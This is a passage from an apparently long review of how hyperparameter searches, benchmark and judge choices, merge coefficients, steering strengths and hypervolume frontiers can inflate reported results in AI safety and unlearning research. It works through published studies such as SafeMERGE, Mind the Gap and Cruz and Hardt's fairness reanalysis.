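| 50 settings against one, scored on fresh prompts | 34.4 | 40.0 | 5.6 |
| 50 settings each, scored on fresh prompts | 34.4 | 34.4 | 0 |

These figures are averages, assuming normally distributed, independent errors. The best of 50 draws lies 2.25 standard deviations from the mean, and the combined standard deviation of the true rates and the noise is 4.95 points, which gives the gain of 11.1. Half of this gain is noise, which disappears on fresh prompts. The other half is a real difference between the two models, but it shouldn't be credited to the new method, because the baseline would have gained as much from the same search.

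A baseline's published settings are usually better than randomly chosen ones, which narrows the gap, but good settings don't always carry over to a new model or task. Chew and colleagues compared two unlearning methods, RMU and KL Min, on the same model, using the same learning rate for both. RMU won clearly at a rate of 0.00001, where KL Min seemed to do nothing, but KL Min won by a wide margin at 0.00005. Five of the eight earlier benchmarks they reviewed had used one shared configuration for every method. When Chew and colleagues tuned nine methods separately, gradient difference, one of the simplest, ranked first on one model and second on the other.

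Several unlearning studies now give each method the same number of tuning attempts. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) gave every method 100 configurations and averaged each over five seeds, which also makes the choice of the best configuration less noisy. Dorna and colleagues allotted 27 trials per method. The grids they list contain between 20 and 27 combinations, but on average chance inflates the best of 27 results only about 0.13 standard errors more than the best of 20.

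Trying the same number of settings for each method doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since 27 settings in a badly chosen range may all be poor. Search budgets are also hard to compare when researchers reuse published models. For Zephyr-7B, Diamant and colleagues downloaded the original researchers' weights for four methods and ran their own search of up to 12 settings for the fifth, OrthoGrad. The downloaded models were presumably also chosen through searches, but we don't know how large those were, so we can't tell which method had the advantage.

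### The benchmark is also a choice

A team can keep its hyperparameters fixed and still change its result by changing the benchmark. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* tested fine-tuned models on 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources. After fine-tuning on GSM8K's mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more often on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 prompts filtered for clearly harmful intent. Llama Guard 3 scored the answers on both benchmarks. A paper that used only one of them could report that learning mathematics made the model safer or less safe, depending on which one it used.

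Two benchmarks can give conflicting results because they contain different kinds of request, and a model can improve on one kind while getting worse on another. Larger benchmarks would not resolve the conflict. If a team picks the benchmark after seeing the scores, testing the model on fresh prompts from the same source will confirm the result without revealing that the team chose the benchmark this way.

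The judge can have a similar effect. Fine-tuning on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, left some models answering harmful requests with a single letter. The judge, Llama Guard, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Qwen-3-4B's harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on ARC. The researchers conclude that the judge scored a lack of capability as a lack of safety. A search that minimised this rate would partly select for coherent answers.

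The same paper shows how the axis used for selection can change the apparent tradeoff. SafeLoRA is a method that adjusts fine-tuned weights to preserve safety training. For each model and task, the researchers had 20 checkpoints, from four settings and five passes through the data. They chose one SafeLoRA checkpoint for accuracy and another for low harmfulness. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K:

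| Model | Accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, most accurate | 68.5 | 6.9 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8 | 3.2 |
| SafeLoRA, least harmful | 49.7 | 2.5 |

SafeLoRA's most accurate checkpoint halves the rate of harmful answers and lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points, while its least harmful checkpoint loses most of what the model learned from fine-tuning. The two checkpoints differ by 18 points in accuracy but only 0.7 points in harmfulness, which is little more than one standard error if their errors are independent. Choosing a checkpoint on safety alone may therefore have given up a large, real gain in capability for a difference in safety that could be noise.

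## Choosing merge coefficients and steering strengths

Every setting in a hyperparameter search needs its own training run, which limits how many a team can try. Model merging and activation steering remove most of that limit because both change a trained model by an amount set by a single number, and changing that number takes almost no computation. Most of the work of trying another value is scoring the resulting model.

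### Two dials

Linear merging averages the parameters of two models that share an architecture:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parents' parameters and $\lambda$ is the merge coefficient. The result is the first parent at $\lambda = 0$ and the second at $\lambda = 1$. In safety work, the first parent is often a model with safety training, and the second is a copy that lost some of its safety when a developer fine-tuned it for a task.

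Steering leaves the parameters alone and changes the model's internal activations while it runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The vector $h$ holds the activations at one layer, $v$ is a fixed direction associated with some behaviour, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Researchers often compute $v$ by averaging the activations on examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average on examples that don't. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the behaviour, and an $\alpha$ of very large magnitude, positive or negative, makes its output incoherent.

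Trying a new setting takes little compute, so the grids can be very fine. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) searches a grid of 100 values for a merge coefficient, from 0.1 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1, and picks the one that does best on a validation set. To save computation, it stops early if ten values in a row bring no improvement.

### How many candidates a dial is worth

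Like neighbouring checkpoints, merges at $\lambda = 0.50$ and $\lambda = 0.51$ give the same answer to almost every prompt, so luck inflates the best score from a hundred values of $\lambda$ much less than the best score from a hundred unrelated models.

To see how much less, suppose that all the settings are equally good and that the correlation between two settings' errors falls linearly with the distance between them, from 1 for identical settings to 0 for opposite ends of the range. This is roughly what happens if individual prompts switch between refusal and compliance at random points in the range. The table gives the expected inflation of the best score, assuming normally distributed errors.

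| Candidates | Inflation (standard errors) | ASR of 14% on 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 9 settings of one dial | 0.87 | 3.0 points |
| 100 settings of one dial | 1.05 | 3.6 points |
| Every possible setting of one dial | 1.13 | 3.9 points |
| 9 independent models | 1.49 | 5.2 points |
| 100 independent models | 2.51 | 8.7 points |

Nine settings are equivalent to about three independent candidates, and 100 settings to about four. Even the finest grid is equivalent to fewer than five. The true number is probably lower for many merges because the two parent models tend to fail on some of the same prompts.

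Particle physicists face the same problem when they search for a particle of unknown mass. They scan a range of masses, and the largest bump in the data looks more significant than it is because it could have appeared anywhere in the range. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) reviews the standard corrections. One of them, from *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (2010), is proportional to the effective number of independent regions in the scan when the signal is strong. Testing more masses within a region therefore adds little to the correction.

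*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* proves a related result for classifiers. If every candidate agrees closely enough with some members of a small group of models, the bound on overfitting depends mainly on the size of the group rather than the number of candidates.

Randomly sampled answers weaken this protection because the sampling noise is independent for each setting, even when two settings are almost identical. If 25 of 100 prompts each had an even chance of refusal or compliance, the best of 100 equally good settings would look about 6 points safer than it is because of this noise alone.

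Extra settings also raise the number of candidates. Some methods have a different threshold for each layer, and others combine several parents with a coefficient for each. For one family of merging methods, *Making Models Unmergeable* sweeps two more settings with ten values each, so a full grid would hold 10,000 combinations. If three settings each counted as four candidates, together they could count as up to 64, which would raise the inflation in the ASR example from 3.6 to about 8 points.

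### A frontier without a safety axis

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, report that merging creates a "Pareto-superior" frontier for accuracy and calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. They merged pre-trained models with the instruction-tuned versions that developers release for chat, trying nine coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9. Their main method was SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line.

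Hu and colleagues marked the best coefficient on each curve using the same benchmark scores that the curve displays. For Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best coefficient was 0.4, which gave an accuracy of 44.3%, compared with 39.8% for the instruction-tuned model. Selection bias cannot explain this 4.5-point gain, because MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions and the standard error is less than half a point. The gain is still 4.3 points at 0.5, the default they suggest.

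The scores also show that trying more options sometimes adds little chance of a lucky result. At each of the nine coefficients, SLERP and linear merging differed by at most 0.16 points on this benchmark, so trying both was hardly more of a search than trying one.

Some of the smaller gains are less certain. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best SLERP merge of Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.0%, compared with 31.5% and 29.1% for its parents. The benchmark has about 1,200 questions, so each score has a standard error of at least 1.3 points. The best of nine settings could easily lead by 1.5 points through luck. The merge's calibration error, however, was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the instruction-tuned parent, and that difference is far too large to be luck.

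Hu and colleagues ran a separate safety sweep because merging brings back parameters from a model without safety training. ToxiGen tests for toxic output, and higher is better. These are the results for Gemma-3-12B:

| Measure | Pre-trained | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | 42.4 | 44.1 | 41.4 | 39.8 |
| MMLU-Pro calibration error | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
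| Following instructions, IFEval (%) | 19.4 | 47.5 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| ToxiGen safety (%) | 43.2 | 43.3 | 58.2 | 86.4 |

At 0.5, the merge beats the instruction-tuned model on both of the paper's MMLU-Pro measures but loses 30 points on following instructions and half of its safety score. At 0.9, it loses almost nothing on the first three rows but still loses 28 points on ToxiGen. The paper's data therefore support a claim about accuracy and calibration on particular benchmarks but rule out extending that claim to safety.

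Hu and colleagues add that no merge is less safe than the pre-trained model, which is already public, but this is slightly inconsistent with their results. For Qwen-2.5-7B, every merge scored 1 to 2.5 points below the pre-trained model on ToxiGen, and most merges of both models scored higher on WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge.

### Choosing on the task and reporting safety

In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) do measure safety. They fine-tuned three safety-trained models on four harmless tasks, then merged each fine-tuned model with the model it started from, using linear merging and the same nine coefficients. They repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds and averaged the scores. In nearly all the tests, the models gave their most likely answer, which removes most of the randomness from generation.

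A plot shows the results for every coefficient. A table gives one merge per model and task, using the coefficient that did best on the task's validation data. For three of the tasks, the validation data was 1,000 examples held out from the training data, and the reported task scores come from other questions.

Nobody used the safety scores to choose the merge coefficient, so the choice did not inflate them. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, linear merging had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than ordinary fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and tied in the other. In nine of the 12, it also had a better task score. If merging made no difference, about three of the 12 should have improved on both by chance. For Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on medical conversations, merging lowered ASR from 30.1% to 0.3% and raised the task score from 0.571 to 0.574.

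This is good evidence that a developer with ordinary validation data can find a useful coefficient, but weaker evidence about how much safety the developer will get, because the rule doesn't include safety. In the same medical example, the chosen SLERP merge had an ASR of 5.8%, 18 times that of the linear merge. Since the two methods usually produce similar models at the same coefficient, selection on the validation data probably led to different coefficients.

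Farn and colleagues planned to train for three passes through the data but switched to an earlier checkpoint after seeing "stronger model performance" there. They don't say which data they used to measure that performance.

### Tuning on the test benchmarks

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, merge only the layers that seem to have become unsafe. They start with two sets of updates to the same model, one from fine-tuning on a task and one from training on safe answers to harmful requests. For each layer, they compare the task update with its projection onto a safety direction, which they calculate from the difference between the model's weights with and without alignment training. If the cosine similarity falls below a threshold $\tau$, they replace the task update with a weighted average:

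$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}} = w\,\Delta W_{\text{task}} + (1-w)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

Raising $\tau$ merges more layers, which improves safety and eventually harms the task score. Lowering $w$ has a similar effect, so Djuhera and colleagues say that $\tau$ and $w$ have to be tuned together. They plotted a sweep of each with the other fixed. They also trained four versions of the safe update on different amounts of data, kept the least harmful one, and compared three merging formulas.

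They made these choices on the same benchmarks they report results for. They acknowledge this and explain that the two harmfulness benchmarks, DirectHarm and HexPhi, have no validation split and that earlier methods also tuned on them.

SafeMERGE's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning is much too large to be selection bias. On Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for GSM8K, it cut the share of harmful answers on DirectHarm from 28.3% to 8.8%, while accuracy moved from 78.2% to 78.5%. It also beat all four rival defences on the task and both harmfulness benchmarks in four of the eight main combinations of model and task, but led on the task by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. GSM8K scores have a standard error of more than one point, so these leads are not evidence of better capability.

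Tuning the competing methods on the test data as well makes the comparison fairer. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* trained 36,000 model variants and found that test-set tuning inflated scores significantly on every benchmark but barely changed the rankings when every model was tuned this way. However, SafeMERGE had more to tune than some competing methods, such as SafeLoRA, which had only a threshold.

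To check for overfitting, Djuhera and colleagues retuned one model on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. They report that the best threshold was about 0.7 and that the scores were "statistically consistent" with the main results, and conclude that searching on the full set doesn't cause overfitting. This check is too weak to support that conclusion. They don't give the scores, and the main results already include the 80%, so the two sets of scores would probably agree even if both were somewhat inflated. They also call 0.7 identical to their default, although the best value for this model in the main search was 0.75.

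The appendix has better evidence. Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on three telecommunications datasets, reusing the thresholds from the earlier tasks and fixing $w$ at 0.7. SafeMERGE had the lowest harmfulness of the five defences on both benchmarks in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The harmful prompts were the same ones used in the earlier tuning, but the fine-tuned models were new, so this does test whether the settings carry over.

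SafeMERGE's task score was on average 0.65 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning's in the eight main combinations, but 0.2 points lower in the 12 telecommunications combinations. This doesn't prove selection bias, because the tasks differ and a single result contributes more than half of the earlier gain. But the results support claiming a large gain in safety with almost no loss in task performance, not a gain in both.

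### Tuning a steering vector on half the questions

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used steering to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. The usual approach builds a vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They asked whether existing vectors for general roles, such as Skeptic or Judge, would work just as well. Their benchmark has 300 philosophical questions, each with two answers, one of which matches the user's opinion.

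They used half the questions for tuning and half for testing. For Gemma 2 27B they tried strengths of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 in both directions, and for Qwen 3 32B they tried a tenth of those values. On each of five random tuning splits, they picked the strength that moved the model furthest in the expected direction compared with random vectors of the same strength. They then fixed the strength they had picked most often and tested it on three other splits.

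The three sceptical roles averaged 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. The effect is measured as the change in the difference between the log-probabilities of the agreeing answer and the other answer.

Tuning and testing were not fully separate. Kelkar and colleagues disclose that 18 to 22 of the 150 questions in each test split also appeared in a tuning set for another split, and they have not measured the effect of this overlap. The effect is probably small, because the tuning only chose among eight widely spaced strengths, and a few shared questions would rarely change the choice.

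Other decisions matter more. Kelkar and colleagues left four of their 11 vectors out of the main analysis after seeing the results, including two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian. Both reduced sycophancy, but on Qwen only when the researchers steered away from the role. Including them at their tuned strengths would lower the average from 68% to 59% on Gemma and from 98% to 92% on Qwen. The order of the two models also depends on the measure. If we count how often the model chose the agreeing answer, the three main roles achieved 103% of the purpose-built vector's effect on Gemma and only 62% on Qwen.

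The study doesn't claim to beat a tradeoff, because it didn't test general capabilities. It checked 16 factual claims, and Qwen answered all of them correctly when steered by the Skeptic or Judge vector. A perfect score on 16 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 17%.

A fourth role, Pacifist, shows why a tuning rule needs both axes. On Qwen, the rule chose a strength of 500 for this role. At that strength, the model repeated the same phrase and answered none of the 16 factual questions. The rule was based only on how far sycophancy moved, so it could not exclude strengths that broke the model.

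### Finding the setting in advance

A sweep over merge coefficients or steering strengths can support two different claims. The first is that some setting beats the baseline, which researchers can establish by picking the best setting and confirming its score on fresh data. The second is that a user could find such a setting before seeing the test results. To support this claim, researchers need a rule for choosing the setting, and they need to report the score of the setting it chooses, even if another setting scored higher.

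Tuning the merge coefficient can raise a method's score substantially. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) swept the coefficient of each rival method and reported the best score, which favors the rivals. According to the paper, one of them, task arithmetic, scores far below its peak at a coefficient of 1, the value a practitioner would naively choose. The best coefficient also varied across the eight image datasets in the average, so even the coefficient with the highest average score worked badly for some of them.

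When validation data is available, the usual rule is to pick the coefficient or strength that scores best on it. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) did this separately for every merging experiment and every seed, then reported accuracy on the test set. Its results therefore include the accuracy lost by sometimes choosing a poor coefficient.

A user without validation data needs a default or a formula. Hu and colleagues' default of 0.5 worked well for accuracy on MMLU-Pro, but they proposed it after seeing the results on the same benchmarks. *CORAM* (2026) tests its formula more strictly. The formula contains a constant that depends on the base model. For each of four base models, the researchers estimated this constant from the other three and used it to predict the coefficient. In three of the sweeps, each covering 12 coefficients, the predicted coefficient scored 0 to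 0.18 points below the best one. A fifth base model needs a different constant, and its coefficient could not be predicted this way because the study included no similar model.

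## Comparing whole frontiers

A team that doesn't want to pick one checkpoint or coefficient can publish the scores of every candidate and compare its method's frontier with those of other methods. Readers can then see how much helpfulness is lost for each gain in safety, and a developer with different priorities can choose a different point. But a frontier consists of the candidates with the best scores, so drawing one still involves selection.

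### Hypervolume

Researchers often compare frontiers by their hypervolume, the area between a frontier and a fixed reference point that stands for poor performance on both axes. (With three axes, it is a volume.) Take the invented models D, B and A, which have attack success rates of 10%, 25% and 40% and over-refusal rates of 30%, 12% and 5%. With the reference point at 50% on both axes, the area is the sum of three vertical strips:

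| ASR range | Lowest ORR available | Area of strip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 25 | 30 (model D) | 15 × 20 = 300 |
| 25 to 40 | 12 (model B) | 15 × 38 = 570 |
| 40 to 50 | 5 (model A) | 10 × 45 = 450 |

The total is 1,320. Adding model E, with an ASR of 15% and an ORR of 10%, raises it to 1,550.

*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives the usual reasons for using hypervolume. Covering a wider range of tradeoffs increases a frontier's hypervolume, and a frontier that dominates another always has a larger hypervolume. A model that refuses everything adds nothing to the hypervolume, because an ORR of 100% lies beyond the reference point.

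The choice of reference point can determine which method wins. E alone covers an area of 1,400, more than A, B and D together. If the reference point moves to 100% on both axes, E covers 7,650, less than the 8,070 that the three older models cover together. *APEX* (2026), which trains an image generator on several objectives, uses the base model's scores as the reference point for its main results. Under that rule, a model counts only if it beats the base model on every axis. With A as the reference point, E would have a hypervolume of zero because it refuses more harmless requests than A.

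Hypervolume also has no natural unit, so it is hard to tell how large a gain is. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of guiding a model's answers with separate reward signals for helpfulness and harmlessness in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*. Their method, CAGE, had a hypervolume of 261.26, against 114.05 for the best rival. That is an improvement of 129%, though they report more than 200%. In a second task with three objectives, the hypervolume rose from 7.17 to 7.26 on 200 prompts. Both methods used the same 31 weightings of the objectives, so neither had more attempts. But Chen and colleagues give no error bars, and a 1% gain on so few prompts is weak evidence.

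A method can also account for a large share of hypervolume by being extreme. *MoMHa* (2026) optimises the instructions and supporting files around a language model for accuracy, safety and low token use. It measured how much volume each of 15 variants covered that no other variant did. Its own method came second with 0.0098, behind DSPy with 0.0104. DSPy combined high accuracy with low efficiency. Few developers may want that combination, but hypervolume doesn't reflect their preferences.

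### Why a measured frontier only grows

Adding a candidate increases a frontier's hypervolume if the new model falls outside the area the frontier already covers, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. When scores are noisy, the area added by lucky candidates is therefore not offset by unlucky ones.

Take the earlier example of equal candidates with a true ASR of 14%, a true ORR of 19% and 100 prompts per axis. With the reference point at 50%, the true hypervolume is 36 × 31 = 1,116, however many candidates there are. The measured hypervolume keeps rising (these averages assume independent, normally distributed errors):

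| Number of equal candidates | Expected hypervolume | Excess over the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,116 | 0% |
| 4 | 1,370 | 23% |
| 16 | 1,570 | 41% |
| 50 | 1,710 | 53% |

If two teams test identical methods, one with 16 settings and the other with four, the frontier from 16 settings will look about 15% larger. This is the same problem as an unequal tuning budget, and plotting every setting doesn't remove it.

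These figures are close to a worst case. Errors shared by all the settings don't inflate the result. A real sweep also spreads its settings from cautious to permissive, and each setting competes mainly with others that make a similar tradeoff. With fifty settings along a long curve, only a handful may compete at any one point.

Scoring all the candidates again on fresh prompts doesn't help if the team then draws a new frontier from the new scores. Different candidates will be lucky, but the expected excess is the same. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* computes each frontier this way, from the test scores of all the models evaluated in a run. If its methods evaluated the same number of models with similar noise, most of the excess would cancel when the methods are compared, but each hypervolume would still be too large.

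Which methods belong on a frontier is also uncertain. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) studied methods that shorten a model's written reasoning and plotted trustworthiness against length. It redrew its frontiers on 10,000 random resamples of each benchmark to see how much they depended on the choice of test examples. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the frontier contained exactly the original set of methods in only 30.8% of resamples. Two of those methods, the baseline and one called TokenSkip, were on the frontier in 91.2% and 99.8% of resamples. The frontiers on the other benchmarks were more stable than the one on HarmBench.

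Researchers who test search algorithms on artificial problems can avoid noise by using exact values, as *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) does. Language model benchmarks have no noiseless version. Branke argues that a measure for noisy problems has to count the mistakes users make when they choose from a frontier whose scores are wrong.

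### Mind the Gap

*Mind the Gap*, by Feurer and colleagues, is about what happens when a team finds a frontier on validation data and then measures the same models on test data. With one metric, this is simple, because the team picks one model and reports its test score. With two, the team has several models, and some of them may turn out to be worse than others on both axes. In this invented example, all three models are on the validation frontier:

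| Model | Validation ASR and ORR (%) | Test ASR and ORR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 30 | 12, 28 |
| Q | 18, 18 | 24, 20 |
| R | 24, 14 | 22, 15 |

On the test data, R dominates Q, which was on the validation frontier partly by luck. Feurer and colleagues give two reasons not to drop Q and compute the hypervolume of only P and R. First, a user who had only the validation scores might have chosen Q, so dropping it overstates what the search delivered. Second, researchers could exploit a rule that drops such models by having their method return as many models as possible, because only the ones that did best on the test data would count.

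They therefore compute two frontiers from the models the search returned. The optimistic frontier keeps the models that no other returned model dominates on the test data, here P and R. The pessimistic frontier keeps the models that dominate no other returned model, here P and Q. With a reference point of 50%, the hypervolume is 1,288 on the validation data, 1,200 for the optimistic frontier and 1,044 for the pessimistic one. The approximation gap is the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic hypervolumes, here 156. It is zero if every model on the validation frontier stays on the frontier in the test data.

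To show that the gap occurs in practice, Feurer and colleagues tuned two kinds of classifier, a random forest and a linear model, to predict credit risk. Their two metrics were precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds). They tried up to 500 random hyperparameter settings for each classifier and got these hypervolumes:

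| Classifier | Settings tried | Validation | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 50 | 0.5660 | 0.5651 | 0.5833 |
| Random forest | 100 | 0.6357 | 0.5972 | 0.6128 |
| Random forest | 200 | 0.6426 | 0.6060 | 0.6272 |
| Random forest | 500 | 0.6563 | 0.5721 | 0.6382 |
| Linear model | 50 | 0.5804 | 0.5970 | 0.5989 |
| Linear model | 100 | 0.5943 | 0.5628 | 0.5798 |
| Linear model | 200 | 0.6330 | 0.5860 | 0.5994 |
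| Linear model | 500 | 0.6340 | 0.5641 | 0.5918 |

The validation hypervolume rises with every increase in the number of settings, as it must, but the test results do not. When the random forest search grew from 200 to 500 settings, its validation hypervolume rose from 0.6426 to 0.6563, while its pessimistic hypervolume fell from 0.6060 to 0.5721. For the linear model, both test values fell over the same range. A team looking only at the validation score would have thought both searches were still improving.

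The optimistic value rose from 0.6272 to 0.6382, so the fall in the pessimistic value to 0.5721 doesn't mean that the larger search found worse models overall. If a search returns ten good models and one that is worse than all of them on both axes, the pessimistic frontier contains only the bad one. A larger search may return more models and so have more chances to include a bad one. Still, a user who has to choose without seeing the test data could pick that model.

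Feurer and colleagues also propose a cautious rule under which one method beats another only if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic hypervolume. The linear model wins after 50 settings, the random forest wins after 200, and neither wins after 500. They report no winner after 100, but by their own figures the forest wins there too (0.5972 against 0.5798). Even a win on hypervolume doesn't establish dominance, because after 200 settings some of the linear models still had tradeoffs that no random forest beat.

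The changing verdicts may be mostly noise. Of the dataset's 1,000 rows, 200 were for validation and 200 for testing, and only about 60 of the test rows were positive. A recall of 70% therefore has a standard error of about 6 points. The pessimistic and optimistic values describe how the returned models compare on one test set. They are not confidence limits, and another test set would give different values. The experiment is good evidence that the gap exists, but it can't show how large the gap usually is.

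### A curve against a point

Many plots show the new method as a curve, with one point per setting, and each baseline as a single point. This favours the new method even without noise. Suppose a method has four settings, with true ASRs of 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% and true ORRs of 30%, 20%, 12% and 5%, respectively. With the reference point at 50% on both axes, the four settings together have a hypervolume of 1,420, while the third alone has 950. If a team plots all four settings as the new method and only the third as a baseline, the new method's hypervolume will be 49% larger even though the two methods are identical.

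A curve can also extend past a baseline without offering a better tradeoff. The new method may reach an ASR of 10% when the baseline's only point is at 25%, but the baseline might also have reached 10% with a higher penalty weight. And where the curve passes close to the baseline's point, several neighbouring settings each have a chance to dominate it by luck.

Research on fair classification ran into this problem on a large scale. A classifier can make more mistakes for some groups of people than for others, and making its error rates more equal usually costs some accuracy. One of the simplest remedies is postprocessing, which leaves the trained model alone and gives each group its own threshold for a positive decision. Hundreds of later papers proposed more elaborate methods and reported that they did better. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*,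 tested those claims. (Hardt was one of the researchers who had proposed postprocessing for this purpose in 2016.)

Cruz and Hardt identified two confounders. The first is that the methods satisfied the fairness requirement to different degrees. Researchers normally ran postprocessing to make error rates exactly equal, which put it at one end of the tradeoff. The newer methods allowed some inequality in exchange for more accuracy. Cruz and Hardt removed this confounder by writing a version of postprocessing that accepts any chosen amount of inequality, so it also traces a curve.

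The second confounder is that the methods started from different underlying models. A new method might look better because it started from a more accurate model, rather than because it made better use of that model. To check, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" each model by choosing the group thresholds that maximised accuracy. This shows how accurate the model would be without the fairness requirement.

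Cruz and Hardt trained more than 11,000 models across 11 prediction tasks, using 50 versions of each of 20 algorithms per task, with random hyperparameters. For each task, they used validation data to find the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, without considering its fairness, and to set its thresholds for each permitted level of inequality. They then scored all the models on test data. In every task, the curve from this model matched or beat all the others, within 95% confidence intervals.

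This result is more convincing because selection bias worked against it. The curve came from one model chosen on separate data, while the rivals had up to 1,000 points on the test data, any of which could have been lucky. Luck could also have had only a small effect, because the five main datasets had between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows. With a fifth of each dataset used for testing, the standard error of the accuracy is below 0.15 percentage points.

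On three of those five datasets, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method. In Cruz and Hardt's view, the method helped by producing better predictions, which postprocessing can use like any others.

The result covers only tabular data, such as census records. In theory, postprocessing should do well when a model's risk scores are close to the best possible, which is plausible for such data but can't be assumed for a language model's refusals. The two confounders apply more readily to safety training. Researchers can address them by starting every method from the same model and varying each baseline's main setting so that the baseline has a curve too.

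### Matching one axis

Researchers can also match methods on one axis and compare them on the other, as the unlearning study did with forgetting scores. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, did this for activation steering, where stronger steering brings out more of the desired trait but makes the text less coherent. Their method, PSR, learns from the model's activations how strongly to steer at each word. They compared it with the usual fixed-strength steering and with asking for the trait in the prompt.

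Prompting has no strength to adjust, so it gives only one point. Heyman and Vandeputte searched for steering strengths that gave nearly the same coherence as prompting and interpolated between the two nearest. They also reported each steering method's result at a coherence of 80, as scored by a judge model. The table shows the average trait score for three traits, including sycophancy:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, coherence 80 | Llama-3.1-8B, coherence of prompting | Qwen2.5-7B, coherence 80 | Qwen2.5-7B, coherence of prompting |
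|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength, one layer | 49.8 | 30.2 | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 98.8 | 74.7 | 83.3 | 60.9 |
| PSR, all layers | 99.2 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | – | 95.7 | – | 71.6 |

At equal coherence on Qwen, fixed-strength steering scores less than half as much as prompting, although at a coherence of 80 it seems to beat prompting by 74.8 to 71.6. One-layer PSR also loses to prompting on both Qwen and Llama once coherence is equal. PSR on all layers still beats prompting, by 12.3 points on Qwen and 0.7 on Llama, but the Llama margin is too small to count with 20 test questions per trait.

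Heyman and Vandeputte tuned their hyperparameters on two other traits, and they chose the strengths to hit a coherence target rather than to maximise the trait score. The search therefore had little opportunity to pick a lucky trait score. But matching doesn't remove noise. If two models have the same measured ORR, their true rates may differ, and the error carries over to the other axis. When a method gives up $b$ points of ASR for each point of ORR it gains, the standard error of its ASR at a matched ORR is

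$$\sqrt{SE_{ASR}^2 + b^2\,SE_{ORR}^2}$$

With standard errors of 3.5 and 3.9 points and $b = 1$, the combined standard error is 5.2 points instead of 3.5. If two curves cross, a team that sees them before choosing the matching level can pick one at which its own method wins.

Some methods have no convenient setting to adjust after training. For unlearning, *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) creates one by merging the unlearned model with the original. It chooses a merge coefficient for each method so that all methods score the same on knowledge the model should keep, then compares how much of the targeted knowledge is gone. The scores can be matched closely because they change smoothly with the coefficient.

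This gives every method a curve with almost no extra work, but the curve describes merged models rather than the ones the methods produced. Lowering a method's learning rate instead might retain the same amount of knowledge with less loss of forgetting. Dorna and colleagues raise a different objection, that the comparison uses one metric, extraction strength, for both forgetting and retained knowledge. They found this metric to be the most reliable of the 12 they tested, but it doesn't detect when a model has forgotten too much or when its answers about the forgotten topics have become gibberish. Two models can therefore score the same on the chosen axis even though one is much less useful.

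### Plotting 2,400 settings

Shkabrii and colleagues use whole frontiers to test PINT, a new unlearning method that trains a model so that its internal representations no longer contain information about the text it has to forget. They compare PINT with six other methods on eight benchmarks, with about 2,400 settings in total. They don't select one setting per method because the selection rule can change the ranking, as Dorna and colleagues had shown.

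On seven of the benchmarks, Shkabrii and colleagues plot one point per setting, for the final model. On the eighth, which tests whether a model can forget 48 training examples "poisoned" with random noise, they also plot intermediate checkpoints. They ran each method nine times and scored a checkpoint every 25 steps. The training times imply about 200 steps per run, so each method has roughly 70 points.

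The paper summarises each frontier by rescaling both axes and taking the area under the curve. An area of 1 means that a method reaches the target level of forgetting with no loss of utility. PINT averages 0.95, and the best of the other methods averages 0.90. PINT comes first or within 1% of first on six of the eight benchmarks. On the poisoned examples, PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the original model's utility, whereas the best of the other methods kept 63%.

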